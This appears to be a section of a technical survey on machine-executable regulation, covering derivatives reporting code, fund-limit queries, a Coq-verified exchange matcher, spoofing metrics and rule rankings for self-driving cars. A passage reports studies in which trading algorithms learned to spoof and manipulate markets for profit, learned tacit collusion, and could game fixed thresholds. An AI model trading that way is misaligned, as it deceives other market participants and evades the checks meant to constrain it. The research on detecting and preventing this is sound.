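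Firms want a common interpretation of reporting rules because they might otherwise report the same trade differently. Suppose two banks agree a swap on an amount that falls from €100 million to €60 million over its life. If a rule requires them to report "the amount" without giving a date, one bank might report €100 million and the other €60 million. Shared code would make both banks report the same figure.

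ISDA (2022) released the first version of the code, for the US derivatives regulator's rules, after the bank BNP Paribas had used it to send data to a test system. By March 2026, the code covered eight sets of reporting rules, and ISDA (2026) had committed to supporting 14 in nine jurisdictions. In *Accelerating Open RegTech*, a 2026 talk for the foundation that hosts the Common Domain Model, Gavronsky and Hsu say that JPMorganChase uses the code as a primary reporting mechanism and that the Japanese exchange group JPX runs it in parallel with live reporting. Mondo Visione reports that the bank Natixis CIB has also put it into production, and ISDA (2026) announced in March that the London Stock Exchange Group had built it into a platform for processing trades.

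The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on adoption. In interviews for ISDA (2025), firms reported that trade-report databases had accepted 100% of their reports under Singapore's rules and 98.2% under the EU's. They also reported savings of up to 50% in ongoing costs. These figures come from adopters and the project's sponsor. Acceptance shows only that a report passed the database's checks. If the shared code implemented a rule incorrectly, every firm using it would report the same wrong figure, and comparing the two sides of a trade would no longer reveal the mistake.

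Much of the work is still manual. Gavronsky and Hsu concede that every firm interprets the regulation first, and call the agreed interpretation a "heroic coordination effort". The reasons for coding decisions were also hard to trace. ISDA (2025) asked for bids to build an AI tool that would search the minutes of working-group meetings for when and why the group made each decision. The tool came out in October 2026, as Srinivasan (2026) reported in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*. A record written at the time of each decision would have been more reliable than one an AI system reconstructs from minutes.

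Before a firm fills in a report, it also has to determine whether the trade is reportable. ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)* page for autumn 2026 lists a request for proposals for a separate tool to help with this.

### Luxembourg's limits on investment funds

The kind of data used in reporting can also show whether a firm has broken a limit. Ceci, Sannier and colleagues, in *When Data Stands Before the Law* (2025), coded the whole of Article 43 of Luxembourg's investment-fund law, which limits how much money funds can put into one place. They found 11 rules in the article, ten limits and one definition, and wrote the limits as queries in SPARQL, a language for searching linked data. The table shows simplified versions of five of these queries.

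| Assets | Issuer or bank | Maximum share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and money-market instruments | Any one issuer | 10% |
| The same assets | All issuers in which the fund holds more than 5%, added together | 40% |
| Deposits | Any one bank | 20% |
| Certain bonds | One EU bank under special supervision | 25% |
| Securities and money-market instruments | One issuer with an EU state guarantee | 35% |

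The query for the first limit adds up the portfolio, groups the relevant holdings by issuer, divides each group by the total and lists every issuer above 10%. A fund that holds 9% in each of five companies passes this query but fails the second, because the five holdings add up to 45%.

A fund can also cross a limit without trading. Suppose a €100 million fund holds €9.5 million of one company's shares, and their price rises by 10% while everything else stays the same. The holding is now worth €10.45 million in a fund of €100.95 million, or 10.4%, so the query reports a breach. EU fund law treats breaches outside the fund's control differently and requires the fund to prioritize correcting them when it sells. A controller would therefore need one formula that forbids purchases above the limit and another that governs how the fund gets back within the limit after a price change. It would also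 need a record of what caused each breach, which a list of holdings doesn't include.

Exceptions made the queries much longer. On a measure that counts operators and search patterns, the query for the 10% rule scored 17 without its exceptions and 35 with them. One exception doesn't work as printed. Its filter for covered bonds checks whether the category "transferable security" is a covered bond, instead of checking the individual holding. The check never succeeds, so the query would flag a fund with 20% in one bank's covered bonds, even though the limit is 25%. This error may be only in the printed version, because the team created its sample data by hand to cover the situations in the article.

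Writing the queries took about 25 hours. An AI assistant based on GPT-4 helped to refine them but didn't produce fully correct rules. Ceci and colleagues had designed their data model around five years of real fund holdings, and found that the data didn't show whether a state had guaranteed an asset or whether two companies belonged to the same group. A fund that holds 8% in each of three companies may comply if they are independent, but the law treats members of one group as a single body, and 24% would be too much. The query can express this rule, but someone has to supply the data on group membership.

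Other gaps concerned the law itself. Before 2021, someone coding the limit on deposits could reasonably have included or excluded the cash that a fund keeps in margin accounts to secure its trades. Luxembourg's regulator then clarified that the limit excludes this cash. For such reasons, Ceci and colleagues conclude that compliance checks of this kind can only be semi-automated.

Legal experts also found it hard to see that a query matched the text of the law, which makes validation difficult. *A Case Study on Modeling and Validating Financial Regulations* describes a workaround in which experts wrote EU reporting rules for a large bank in structured English and software translated them into formal logic.

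### Machine-readable and executable rulebooks

Regulators sometimes call a rulebook machine-readable when a computer can search it but not apply it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, has about 850 rules. Atkinson and Potvin recount in *'Datafying' Financial Market Regulations* that FINRA began building a standard vocabulary for these rules in 2018. In late 2022, it released a search tool and a data service covering the 40 most viewed rules.

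With these tools, a broker's software can find FINRA's rule on borrowing from or lending to customers, but it can't determine whether a particular loan is allowed. To make that possible, someone would have to turn the rule's conditions into predicates and connect them to facts about the broker and the customer. Atkinson and Potvin tried the first step on two rules. They used a language model to help rewrite the rules as simple statements and arranged these in a table of conditions and results.

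A joint rule from several US financial regulators, which took effect on 1 October 2026, sets standards that make the data in firms' reports machine-readable, according to Mondaq's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards To Implement The Financial Data Transparency Act*. The rule will affect firms only as each agency applies it to particular reports over the next two years.

| What a regulator publishes | What software can do with it |
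|---|---|
| Rules with searchable labels | Find the rules on a topic |
| A data standard | Read and compare the figures in reports |
| Executable rules | Compute a required figure or check a limit |

A specification requires the last of these, but the other two help. Labels make it easier to list the rules that apply, and a data standard makes it easier to evaluate predicates.

### Stating an exchange's matching rules in Coq

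An exchange's matching rules suit formal proof better than any other part of financial regulation. Its software receives every relevant fact as an exact number, and the result depends on nothing outside the software. Even so, a US regulator found that NYSE Arca had failed to execute certain orders that its own rules required it to execute.

Sarswat and Singh (2019), in *Formal verification of trading in financial markets*, began with auctions that collect orders for a while and then match them all at once. They used Coq, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle. A buy order, or bid, has a maximum price, and a sell order, or ask, has a minimum price. The two can trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A set of trades is fair to buyers if it satisfies this condition:

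for all bids b and b′: if b > b′ and b′ trades, then b trades

The corresponding condition for sellers gives priority to lower asks. Sarswat and Singh proved that fairness never reduces the number of trades. The idea is that if a bid of €9 trades while a bid of €10 is left out, the higher bid can take its place, because a buyer willing to pay €10 can accept any price that suits the lower bidder.

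A single price for everyone can, however, reduce the number of trades. With bids of €10 and €6 and asks of €8 and €4, two trades are possible if the €10 bid meets the €8 ask and the €6 bid meets the €4 ask. No single price suits all four traders, so an auction with one price can complete only one trade. No auction could therefore always meet a regulator's demand for both a single price and the largest possible number of trades, and trying to prove that an auction did so would expose the conflict.

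Most trading takes place in continuous markets, where the exchange matches each order as soon as it arrives. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, showed that three properties are enough to specify this process:

- **Price-time priority.** Better prices trade first, and earlier orders go first at the same price. If an incoming order trades with a waiting order, every waiting order with higher priority must trade in full.
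- **Positive bid-ask spread.** After each step, no two waiting orders could trade with each other.
- **Conservation.** The exchange doesn't lose, invent or alter orders. Whatever part of an order doesn't trade stays in the book with its original price and time.

Suppose three sell orders are waiting.

| Order | Arrival | Quantity | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9:00 | 40 | €21 |
| S2 | 9:01 | 30 | €20 |
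| S3 | 9:02 | 50 | €20 |

At 9:03, a buyer asks for 60 units at up to €21. S2 and S3 have the best price, and S2 arrived first. The buyer therefore gets 30 units from S2 and 30 from S3. S3 stays in the book with 20 units, and S1 doesn't trade even though it arrived before the others.

Each property rules out a different mistake. If the exchange took 50 units from S3 and 10 from S2, it would break price-time priority, because S2 should sell all its units before S3 sells any. If it took 30 from S2 and only 10 from S3, it would break the spread property, because the buyer would still be bidding €21 for 20 units while S3 offered them at €20. If the exchange made the right trades but left S3 with 50 units in the book, it would break conservation.

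### Checking real trades with a verified program

Garg and Sarswat proved that any two programs with these three properties produce the same matches from the same orders. They also wrote a matching program and proved that it has all three, so the properties are consistent. Their Coq development is about 6,000 lines long. Coq, like Isabelle, can generate a working program from such a development.

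The uniqueness proof lets a regulator check an exchange without seeing its source code. The regulator runs the verified program on the exchange's log of orders and compares the results with the exchange's log of trades. Any mismatch means the exchange broke at least one of the properties. The traffic formulas can't support such a comparison, because they allow a car to drive lawfully in many different ways.

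The first checker took a few seconds for tens of thousands of orders but would have needed days for ten million. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, cut the time for ten million orders to under two minutes by storing orders in balanced search trees, which speed up insertion and deletion. They proved that the new program always gives the same output as the old one, instead of repeating the original proofs for it. They also found and filled serious gaps in what Coq's standard library guarantees about its search trees.

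The checker relies on the recorded arrival times, so it can't detect an exchange that gives some traders a faster connection or records their orders as arriving earlier than they did. The three properties also allow any trade price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. In the example, S2's units could trade at €20 or €21, so a regulator would have to check the exchange's pricing rule separately. The properties apply only to the exchange, which can satisfy them even when it matches a trader's misleading orders.

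### Measuring spoofing

Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader plans to cancel. US law on futures trading defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

Suppose a trader wants to sell 10 units at €20, but the best bid is €19. The trader offers the 10 units and also bids for 100 units at €19. Other traders see strong demand, expect the price to rise and buy the 10 units at €20. The trader then cancels the large bid.

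Two common measurable proxies for the trader's intent are

- cancellation rate = quantity cancelled / quantity ordered
- order imbalance = (quantity bid − quantity offered) / (quantity bid + quantity offered)

In the example, the trader cancels 100 of 110 units, a rate of 91%. The imbalance before the sale is (100 − 10)/(100 + 10), or 0.82, where 0 would mean equal orders on both sides. A formula in metric temporal logic can add the sequence of events:

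G( LargeBid ∧ SmallSale ⇒ ¬F[0,1] CancelLargeBid )

It forbids a trader who has a large bid in the market and makes a small sale from cancelling the bid within one second.

An honest market maker can also violate this formula. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose one has sold more units than it owns and needs to buy some back. It bids for 100 units at €19 and offers only 10 at €20. Someone buys the 10 units. Half a second later, the price of a related contract falls, so the market maker cancels its bid and enters a lower one. Up to and including the cancellation, its orders are identical to the spoofer's, with the same imbalance, cancellation rate and delay.

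A longer record makes it easier to tell spoofers from honest traders, because an honest trader's large orders should sometimes trade. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the appeal of the first US criminal conviction for spoofing, the court noted that about 36% of Michael Coscia's small orders on one exchange had traded, but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. The programmer who built the trading software also testified for the prosecution. A court can consider such testimony and thousands of past orders after the fact, but a controller has to decide about each new order as it arrives.

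A learning algorithm may also find ways around thresholds. If it must not cancel within one second, it may learn to cancel after 1.1 seconds, or to split the large bid into ten small ones. A stricter specification could allow a cancellation only for a listed reason, such as a price change of a certain size or an equipment fault, and limit every order to a quantity that the controller could deliver or use. This would forbid some lawful trading, and a controller that could predict price changes could still evade the rule by placing an order just before it expected a permitted reason to cancel.

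The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand, and that part of its definition doesn't mention intent. A verifier applying it wouldn't have to establish the trader's intent, which is unobservable, but would need a world model of how other traders interpret the orders. The section "Handling vague terms, intent and official discretion" discusses the general problem of proving intent, and the worked example for a power plant covers the separate manipulation rules for electricity markets.

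### Trading algorithms that learned to manipulate

A trading algorithm can learn to manipulate a market without being told to. Takanobu Mizuta tested this in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020) with a genetic algorithm, which improves trading strategies by repeatedly varying and selecting them, in a simulated market where its own orders affected prices. Mizuta had not given it a manipulative strategy, but the most profitable strategy it found was manipulation.

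In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a hand-coded spoofer into a simulated stock market and trained a program to recognize its pattern of activity. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, and rewarded it only for profit. The agent learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the recognizer to lower the agent's reward for spoofing, the agent stopped and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

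Byrd's recognizer is a learned predicate for conduct that nobody had defined formally. It is useful for guiding training, but it was trained on one hand-coded spoofer and may miss other forms of manipulation, so a low score does not prove that an agent's trading is lawful.

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas worked out when a market-making algorithm is likely to learn to manipulate an order book. In their model, the algorithm manipulates more often when it is more tolerant of the risk of holding a large stock of assets. They tested the model's conditions on order data from Nasdaq and found that the market was conducive to this kind of learning. This doesn't show that any algorithm trading on Nasdaq had learned to manipulate.

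The simulation results depend on how the researchers programmed the other traders, because spoofing is profitable only if those traders react to the orders they see. Verification that relies on a world model has the same limitation. If the model's simulated traders ignore waiting orders, a large false bid will never move the price, and a verifier will find no harm in a controller that spoofs.

Some harms may not be visible in any single trader's orders. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets with several reinforcement-learning traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The traders learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating. In some conditions they learned to punish aggressive trading, and in others a shared bias in how they learned discouraged them from competing. A limit on cancellations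 or order imbalance would not prevent this, because each trader could comply while all of them avoided competing aggressively.

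## Handling conflicts between rules and lawful exceptions

A van has broken down on a two-way road with a solid centre line, and a self-driving car has stopped behind it. The car could pass within its lane, but only 40 cm from the van, and its specification requires a gap of 1 m. To leave that gap, it would have to cross the line, which the specification forbids. If the car follows every rule literally, it must wait until someone moves the van.

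A car can satisfy all of these rules by waiting, so they don't contradict each other, and a verifier would certify a car that waits for hours. A conflict appears only once the specification also requires the car to make progress. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) points out a similar gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. One of those rules, "right of way is given, not taken", allows every car at a junction to stand still, so the paper suggests adding that some car must receive the right of way.

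Whether a car may lawfully cross a solid line when its lane is blocked depends on the country. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) report that German rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but make exceptions in some situations, such as a blocked lane. In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) treat the same manoeuvre as a breach of French rules, though they think nobody would blame a driver who waited a reasonable time and crossed safely. A specification should distinguish lawful exceptions from tolerated breaches.

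### Writing exceptions into the formula

The most direct solution is to write the exception into the rule itself. In temporal logic, the ban on crossing is G(¬CrossLine). With an exception for blocked lanes it becomes

G( CrossLine ⇒ LaneBlocked ∧ OncomingLaneClear )

The car may now cross whenever both conditions hold, but it may also keep waiting.

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, used this method for red lights in Germany. Their basic formula requires a car at a red light to stand still with the stop line just ahead. They then added an alternative for emergency vehicles, shown here in shorter notation:

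G( AtIntersection ∧ RedLight ⇒ (StopLineAhead ∧ Standstill) ∨ (PriorityVehicleBehind ∧ CrossStopLine) )

They tested it on a simulated scenario in which the car crosses the line to let an emergency vehicle through, and on an altered version in which the car stays put and the two collide. They count the second as a breach, but the printed formula would accept it, because a car standing still behind the line satisfies the first alternative. The formula permits the car to make way without requiring it to. That duty needs a formula of its own, such as

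G( PriorityVehicleBehind ∧ RoomToMove ⇒ F[0,5] MakesWay )

Coded exceptions are easy to read, and a lawyer can compare each one with a legal provision. Checking them needn't take much computing time, although Manas and Paschke's monitor took about 2.7 seconds per rule. They suggest running it only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

The main weakness is incompleteness. Morignot and Nashashibi's rule lets a car cross the line if it is behind another car, its waiting time has run out and the opposite lane is clear. The rule has no condition about why the other car stopped, so a car in a long queue at a red light would also qualify. A companion rule sends the car onto the pavement but doesn't require the pavement to be clear of pedestrians.

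Exceptions also interact. A police officer beside the van might wave the car across the line or hold it back, and either signal changes what the formula should require. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider it often intractable to list every combination of conflicting rules in advance.

### Defeasible deontic logic

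Like prioritized default logic, defeasible deontic logic keeps rules separate and lets stronger ones override weaker ones. It also distinguishes obligations [O], prohibitions [F] and permissions [P]. A method for coding traffic rules in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) builds on five components:

- facts
- strict rules, which have no exceptions
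- defeasible rules, which contrary evidence can defeat
- defeaters, which can block a conclusion but not establish one
- a superiority relation, which determines which rule wins a conflict

The van needs three defeasible rules:

- r1: SolidLine ⇒ [F] CrossLine
- r2: LaneBlocked, OncomingLaneClear ⇒ [P] CrossLine
- r3: OfficerHoldsTraffic ⇒ [F] CrossLine

The superiority relation is r2 > r1 and r3 > r2. If there is no officer, r2 defeats r1 and the car may cross. If an officer holds up a hand, r3 defeats r2 and the car must stay where it is. Adding the officer required one new rule and one new priority, but no changes to r1 or r2.

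Under § 36(1) of the German road traffic code, police signals and directions take precedence over all other rules, although drivers must still take care. A court should have little trouble with this ranking because lawmakers set it themselves. Published formalizations do not yet cover it. Manas and Paschke tested only two exceptions, one for emergency vehicles and one for pedestrians crossing while cars have a green light, and the German intersection formulas exclude police signals.

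The logic is sceptical, so it draws no conclusion when two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior. If the coder forgot to include r2 > r1, the program would find neither a permission nor a prohibition. A controller therefore needs a fallback, such as never crossing without a proven permission.

The method in the *Proceedings* also includes compensatory obligations, which arise when someone breaks a rule. For example, a car that has crossed the line could have a duty to return as soon as it safely can. The formula G(¬CrossLine) can't express this, because a single crossing makes it false for the whole drive.

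Michael Maher proved in 2001 that, for the basic propositional version of defeasible logic, a program can find all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. LegalRuleML, a standard file format, supports both deontic operators and overridable rules, according to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022). The best-known traffic example is a model of the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, which *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) credits to Bhuiyan. Manas and Paschke object that this model covers only written norms and leaves out what drivers learn from experience.

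Classifying actions as permitted or forbidden does little to help a controller choose when every available action is forbidden. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* rewrites the duty not to hit the car in front so that it lapses once a collision is unavoidable. The controller is then not required to do the impossible, but the lapsed duty does not rank a slower collision above a faster one.

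### Ranking rules in a rulebook

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for nuTonomy's cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a manoeuvre a score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the breach. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above it, and for a collision with a person, the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

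Manoeuvre x is at least as good as manoeuvre y if, for every rule that x breaks more severely than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less severely. When every rule has its own rank, this means comparing manoeuvres on the top rule and using each lower rule only to break ties.

Suppose the oncoming lane is clear and the car behind the van has three options, none of which causes a collision.

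| Manoeuvre | Progress (1 if the car stays stuck) | Clearance (shortfall from 1 m) | Lane (distance over the line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m |

If progress ranks first, clearance second and lane-keeping third, waiting is eliminated because it makes less progress than the other two manoeuvres. Those two tie on progress, so crossing the line is chosen because it leaves more clearance, though swapping two of the rules changes the choice.

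| Ranking, highest first | Change from the first ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, clearance, lane | None | Cross the line |
| Progress, lane, clearance | Clearance and lane swapped | Squeeze past |
| Lane, clearance, progress | Progress and lane swapped | Wait |

Censi and colleagues found the same effect when their planner had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when the order was reversed. A designer can also leave the two rules unranked, in which case both ways of passing rank above waiting and the planner may choose either.

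Halder and colleagues' paper shows how easily such a choice can be made without notice. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, progress ranks above lane-keeping, so the car drives around it. In their larger test with 12 rules, lane-keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last, so a car using that list would wait behind such a vehicle. The same list ranks making way for an ambulance third, so at a simulated intersection the car left its lane to let an ambulance pass and then returned, although the lane-keeping rule contained no exception for ambulances.

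### Computing cost and acceptable risk

The usual way to apply a strict ranking is to optimize the top rule, fix that result, optimize the next rule, and so on. In Halder and colleagues' tests on 1,750 traffic scenarios, this took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in about half of them. They cut the average to 0.38 seconds by sorting breaches into a few levels of severity and combining the levels into one number. For the broken-down vehicle, that number is

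32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The collision level is 0 or 1, the progress level is at most 6 and the lane level is at most 3. The two lower rules therefore add at most 27 to the score, less than the 32 for a collision. The best manoeuvre, passing the vehicle and returning promptly, has levels 0, 1 and 1 and scores 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0 and scores 20.

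Sorting breaches into levels also stops tiny differences in how badly a high-ranked rule is broken from deciding which action the car takes. This problem is acute for collision risk, because crossing into the oncoming lane is nearly always slightly riskier than waiting. If the top rule is to minimize collision risk, the car will almost never pass the van.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, solves this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk and ranking manoeuvres only by their excess:

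excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Suppose the collision risk is 1 in 10 million for waiting and 3 in 10 million for crossing. With a threshold of 1 in a million, both options have an excess of zero, so the car crosses because that makes more progress. Near a blind bend, the risk of crossing might be 5 in a million, an excess of 4 in a million, and the car would wait. Traffic codes don't contain such a threshold, so someone has to choose it.

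### Whether a court would accept the ranking

In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They argued that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that affect safety and liability, after public debate. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow prioritized rules.

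In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared ahead of a car, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions for which the car was at fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but puts the people in both vehicles at greater risk.

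A court would probably judge the manoeuvre rather than the ranking of rules that produced it. German law on regulatory offences recognizes a defence of necessity, which justifies a breach that averts a present danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. This defence could cover a car that crosses the line to avoid a child, but it is much weaker for a car that is merely stuck. A manufacturer that ranks progress above lane-keeping should therefore be able to point to a specific exception for blocked lanes.

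### Whether planned breaches give an optimizer a licence

A rulebook ranks its rules and lets an optimizer break one whenever doing so serves a higher-ranked rule, whereas a ban rules the action out. If "progress" means travel time and ranks above lane-keeping, a car will cross a solid line to avoid losing one second behind a cyclist.

Replacing the strict ranking with weights creates a different loophole. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Their controller is fast, with a median of 28 milliseconds per plan, but they acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one. Penalties also grow with the square of the breach, so small breaches add almost no penalty.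 With a weight of 10,000, a breach of 1 unit adds a penalty of 10,000, but a breach of 0.01 adds only 1.

In 150 simulated scenarios, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules matched that of recorded human driving, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. The tiers are also open to challenge, because headway is in the lowest one, below comfort, although many countries legally require drivers to keep a sufficient distance.

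Supporters of rulebooks can reply that sometimes every option breaks a rule, and a car without a ranking of the rules will still do something. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible situation, because the car must always choose the least bad outcome. This is a good argument for ranking rules in emergencies, but it is weaker in the case of the van, where waiting is lawful and safe.

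Another approach is to allow breaches only as a last resort. In Halder and colleagues' design, the car first searches for a plan that satisfies every rule and turns to ranked breaches only if it finds none. They recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve the result, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused. This approach depends heavily on how far ahead the car plans. Their planner looks three seconds ahead, and in an ordinary queue at a red light no lawful plan makes progress in that time.

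Bogdoll and colleagues instead relax the rules only in a particular situation. They trained a driving agent by trial and error and cut its penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth when it approached an obstacle. In training, the simulator told the agent where the obstacles were. A real car would have to recognize them itself, and could mistake queued traffic for a broken-down vehicle.

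Records help people find abuses afterwards. Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller logs how far it relaxed each rule in every planning cycle, ten times a second. An investigator can use such a log to distinguish a car that crossed the line once to pass a van from one that crosses it every morning to skip a queue. The log could also be evidence that the manufacturer planned the breach.

None of these safeguards stops a car from creating the conflict itself. A car could use a turning lane to pass a queue until it can stay on its route only by crossing a solid line. To prevent this, a specification can rank route and travel time below every traffic rule, so that the car has to turn and take a detour. Only a narrow predicate, such as "a broken-down vehicle has blocked the only lane for two minutes", should rank above lane-keeping, and only where the law allows the car to pass.

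## Drafting with language models and checking the result against the law

People wrote most of the formal rules described so far by hand, which is slow. A language model can draft such rules much faster, and a compiler can reject drafts that aren't valid code, but a valid draft can still misstate the law. Checking that a draft matches the meaning of the law is called validation. It differs from verification, which assumes the formal rule is correct and checks whether a system obeys it.

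### From court rulings to Prolog in four stages

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, published in September 2026, describes a pipeline that translates traffic rules with a single prompt. The team tested it on twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. Under one of them, a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. The prompt takes GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, through four stages:

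1. The model picks out who acts (the driver), the regulated action (overtaking), how it happens (by using the oncoming lane), the condition (a solid white line), the kind of rule (a prohibition) and any exceptions. It also lists facts that the rule takes for granted, for instance that the line separates traffic in opposite directions.
2. It describes the scene in ordinary language. Here, a driver behind a slower vehicle would have to cross the line to pass it.
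3. It turns the roles and the scene into Prolog and explains its choices in a short paragraph.
4. It prints the rule, the roles, the scene, the code and the explanation in a fixed format, so that a reviewer can trace each part of the code to its source.

In simplified form, the code for this rule is:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
  same_lane(D, V, Lane),
  oncoming_lane(Other, Lane),
  solid_line_between(Lane, Other),
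  overtakes_using(D, V, Other).
```

The last condition is easy to forget. Without it, the program would ban all overtaking on such a road, but another rule in the test set allows overtaking without touching the line.

The team compared the pipeline with two simpler prompts, both of which contained 19 worked examples.

| Prompt | Input | Worked examples | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
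| Controlled English | Rule rewritten in a restricted form of English | 19 | 11 |
| Direct | Original wording | 19 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Original wording | None | 15 |

The four-stage prompt got four rules right that the direct prompt got wrong, but it got one wrong that the direct prompt got right. With so few rules, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The direct prompt produced code that treated a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left as one for traffic doing both. All three prompts failed on a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking in a narrow lane if there is no room to finish without crossing the line. Their code did not connect the ban to the lane's width. The four-stage prompt also failed on a rule that a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule doesn't tell a driver to do or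 avoid anything, so it fits poorly into the roles of the first stage.

Prolog has no temporal operators, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. For vague terms, the model often wrote a predicate such as "safe distance" without specifying the distance in metres.

The pipeline also depended on earlier human work, since the courts had already made the rules fairly concrete and the team supplied 60 predicates taken from hand-written translations. The team then graded each translation separately, which hides conflicts between them. One rule in the set forbids drivers to cross a solid white line on the carriageway, and another lets them cross a solid white line that marks the carriageway's edge. A program containing both would forbid and permit the same act unless one rule took priority, and the team reports that the model didn't consistently set such priorities.

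### Other drafting systems for traffic rules

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used language models to translate 50 traffic rules into metric temporal logic. GPT-4 got about 73% right when the prompt contained two examples with step-by-step reasoning, and 44% when it contained the examples alone. All of its formulas were syntactically valid, so a syntax check would have caught none of the mistakes. Most of the mistakes were wrong logical connectives, and the next most common were wrong predicates. For instance, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or" in logic, because no car can be at both at once.

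The team had replaced some vague phrases before giving the text to the models. For example, German law requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they can control the vehicle, and the team replaced this with a requirement to stay below the speed limit. But a driver can lose control on an icy road well below the limit, so a translation could match the team's reference formula and still misstate the law.

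Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, start from a goal instead of a legal text. They gave GPT-4o mini a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, and a list of legal and safety principles. The model listed conditions for reaching the goal, merged duplicates, judged which conditions were necessary or sufficient, and translated them into logic. The formula for one condition, a sufficient distance from other vehicles, states that a car has safe gaps in front and behind whenever traffic is not dense. This claim is dubious, imposes no duty on the car, and does not apply to the chosen scenario, in which traffic is dense.

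Rehan and colleagues' design includes a verification stage that should reject invalid syntax, contradictions and unsafe rules. However, they tested only the drafting stage, using two driving scenarios, and leave automatic conflict detection to future work. ChatGPT had also written some of the reference principles, so they were partly checking the model's reasoning against another model's text.

### Tax forms, Catala and solvers

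Newer models do much better on material with a clear structure. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) translated US tax forms and their instructions into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, with one function for each box on a form. The program filled in sample returns, and whenever a box differed from the known answer, the language model rewrote that box's function. The team then froze the program and tested it on returns that accountants had written independently.

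For tax year 2024, GPT-6's program filled in every box of all 51 test returns correctly before any repairs. For 2025, it got 95% of returns entirely right before repairs and 100% after. When GPT-6 filled in the 2025 returns without writing a program, it got at most 66% right, even with web search. Repairs can also introduce errors. When GPT-6 revised the 2024 program without being told which boxes were wrong, its score fell from 100% to 86%.

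Tax forms suit this method unusually well. Officials have already turned the statute into instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and a completed return shows every intermediate value, so errors are easy to find. The test therefore compared the program with the forms, which have less legal authority than the statute.

Results for statutes are more modest. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. This figure doesn't measure how much of the code was legally right. *Closing the Loop* proposes extending Catala with duties and time, and passing the model's drafts to a small trusted program that doesn't rely on a language model. That program can show that a conclusion follows from the code, but it can't detect a condition the model left out.

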